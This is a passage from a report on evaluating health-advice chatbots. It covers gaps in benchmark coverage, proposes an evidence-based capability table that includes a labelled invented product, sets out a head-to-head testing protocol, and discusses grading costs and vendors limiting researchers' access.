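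They were right not to reconstruct the missing details from memory, but by then nobody could recover them. The CHART Collaborative suggests using the checklist early when writing a paper, but researchers need it before they send the first question so that they can record details like these.

### Which patients and tasks do the benchmarks cover?

A study can describe its method completely and still give little information about the people behind its questions. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple examined this problem in six public benchmarks, including HealthBench, in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026). They removed questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707 from consumers. About 92% of these were single messages with no earlier conversation.

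They compared what people were asking for with the reasons Americans visit doctors' offices:

| | Benchmark questions | Visits to doctors' offices |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 1.3% of the questions concerned diabetes, and 0.7% concerned high blood pressure. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary, appeared in 0.6%. Malaria and tuberculosis together accounted for 64 questions, compared with 365 for COVID-19.

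Children were the subject of 6.4% of the questions, and people over 65 were the subject of 4.6%. These two groups often need different doses or take several medicines, so a chatbot's average score may not apply to them.

Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions and self-harm in 36. Most of these were posts from an online medical forum. Only nine of the 73 came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes HealthBench's conversations. Specialized tests such as SAFE-Teen and VERA-MH cover conversations about suicide, so the gap is in these six benchmarks, not in all research. But a company that reports only a general benchmark score has given almost no evidence of how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

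A language model, GPT-5.2, sorted most of the questions into categories, and two physicians who checked 80 of them found 97% of the labels reasonable. Other problems give more reason for caution about the figures. The researchers inferred age from clues in the question, and many older people don't mention their age, so the 4.6% figure for older people is probably too low. Visits to doctors are an imperfect standard because people may ask a chatbot about things they would never make an appointment for. 3,271 of the questions came from only 857 cases built on fitness-tracker data, each turned into three or five prompts. All of these were low-risk single messages, which raises the averages.

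Rajkomar and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from these benchmarks whether chatbots perform worse on the missing topics, which they did not test themselves. They propose that every benchmark publish a "query profile" listing its topics, the users' aims, the amount of background in the questions, the level of risk, and the share of questions that include test results or other data. They have released free software that produces one. A clinic for older people could then quickly see that a benchmark had hardly any questions about patients like its own.

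### A replacement for the capability table

Ticks and half-marks leave out almost everything that CHART asks researchers to report. A more useful table would have one row for each product and function, with enough detail for readers to check it. The example below shows two such rows, printed as columns to fit the page. The first uses real results from Miao and colleagues. The second is for Chatbot Z, the invented product whose maker had shown its emergency alert only in a demonstration.

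| | ChatGPT | Chatbot Z (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise function | Answers one written question in English about bacterial vaginosis without unsafe advice | Alerts a clinician when a patient mentions chest pain or suicidal thoughts |
| Product and version | ChatGPT website, with the model name displayed that day; free or paid version unknown | Version 2.1 |
| Date of test | July 10–14, 2026 | Unknown |
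| Source | Miao and colleagues, September 2026 | Vendor's demonstration video, October 2026 |
| Who tested it | Clinicians at Chinese hospitals and a health center; graders knew which chatbot they were grading | Vendor |
| Result | 4 of 61 answers unsafe or potentially unsafe: 6.6% (95% interval 2.6% to 15.7%) | Unknown |
| Variation between repeated answers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vendor's correction | Not requested for this example | Supplied the version number but no test results |

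An ordinary table would probably tick "answers women's health questions" for ChatGPT and "emergency alerts" for Chatbot Z. Here, a buyer can see that one function has modest evidence and the other has none.

Reporting the interval also helps keep readers from ranking products on too little evidence. Doubao gave nine unsafe answers to the same 61 questions, or 14.8%, with an interval from 8.0% to 25.7%. That is more than twice ChatGPT's rate, but the test didn't detect an overall difference in safety among the five chatbots. Sixty-one questions are also too few to show that a chatbot is safe, because even one with no unsafe answers would have had an interval reaching 5.9% by the same method.

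The author should write down each function before looking for evidence, and word it so that two people would agree on what counts. "Handles emergencies" is too vague. The author should enter "unknown" after finding no evidence, and a cross only if the vendor says the product lacks the function or a test shows that the function is missing.

Before publication, the author sends each vendor its own rows, with the same deadline for all, perhaps two weeks. A vendor can correct a fact by supplying a document or a way to check it, but it can't delete a result it dislikes. The author can print the vendor's objection beside the result. If the author sells one of the products, that product needs the same evidence and cutoff date as its rivals. The table leaves out planned features for every product, even those due next month.

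This table is much longer than a grid of ticks. A buyer comparing five products on eight functions would have to read 40 rows. Documenting three or four functions that matter properly is better than filling 40 rows with "unknown".

### A short protocol for a head-to-head test

Many cells will stay empty until somebody runs a test. A test that avoids the main problems in earlier studies could follow these steps:

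1. Before sending any questions, the researchers publicly register the products, the functions to test, the intended users, one main outcome and the analysis. For a claim of similar safety, they also register a non-inferiority margin.
2. They take cases from sources with no tie to any of the vendors, publish a profile of the patients and tasks, and keep some of the cases private.
3. They use the version that ordinary users get and record its name, settings and subscription tier. If they also use an API, they do so for every product that offers one. They test all the products in the same week, in random order.
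4. Each product gets the same case files and the same simulated patient or actors. The researchers run each case several times and keep every transcript, including crashes and refusals.
5. Graders don't know which product they are judging. The researchers save the original ratings before any discussion and report how well they agreed.
6. Vendors may help pay for the test and correct facts about their products. They don't choose the cases, recruit the graders, analyze the results or decide whether to publish.
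7. The researchers publish the results as rows in the table, together with the ratings, the code and as many transcripts as privacy and the secrecy of the private cases allow.
8. When a vendor changes its model, the researchers mark the row as out of date. They then retest the product on a sample of old and new cases, and repeat the full test if the results have changed by more than an amount they set in advance.

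The last step needs vendors to cooperate, since outsiders can't see some updates. Researchers can partly make up for this by repeating a small sample of the comparison on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

### Who would pay, and who would allow it?

Computing usually costs little compared with doctors' time. Suppose researchers test four products on 200 cases and run each case three times, producing 2,400 conversations. If three doctors each grade every conversation and spend ten minutes on each, they will work 1,200 hours in total, which costs $180,000 at $150 an hour. The grading time and hourly rate are assumptions.

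The researchers could save money by having doctors grade one run of each case and an LLM judge, checked against the doctors' ratings, grade the other two. That would cut the doctors' time to 400 hours and the cost to $60,000. But 200 cases aren't enough for a strong claim about safety. Even with this cheaper method, the doctors would cost about $465,000 for the 1,550 cases in the earlier non-inferiority example.

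Few clinics could pay for that on their own, and the result might be out of date within months. Hospitals considering the same products could share one test, and the CHART Collaborative calls on research funders to invest in high-quality benchmarks and validation studies. A smaller test can still be useful if the conclusions drawn from it are limited. Sixty cases may be enough to show that a chatbot often misses emergencies, but not enough to show that it rarely misses them.

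Access to a chatbot can be a harder problem than money. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* notes that companies may have an incentive to restrict access to their models or conceal how they work. OpenEvidence, for example, would grant researchers API access only case by case. A vendor that can turn down testers can select those it expects to be favorable.

If a vendor refuses access, researchers may still be able to test the product through an ordinary account, provided its terms allow this. Otherwise, they can enter "access refused" in the table, with the date and any reason the vendor gave. If they left the product out, the vendor could refuse without consequence. The entry doesn't show that the product is bad, though, and a vendor may have a fair objection to a particular test. Hospitals have more influence than researchers because they can refuse to buy a product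 unless the vendor allows independent testing and publication of the results.
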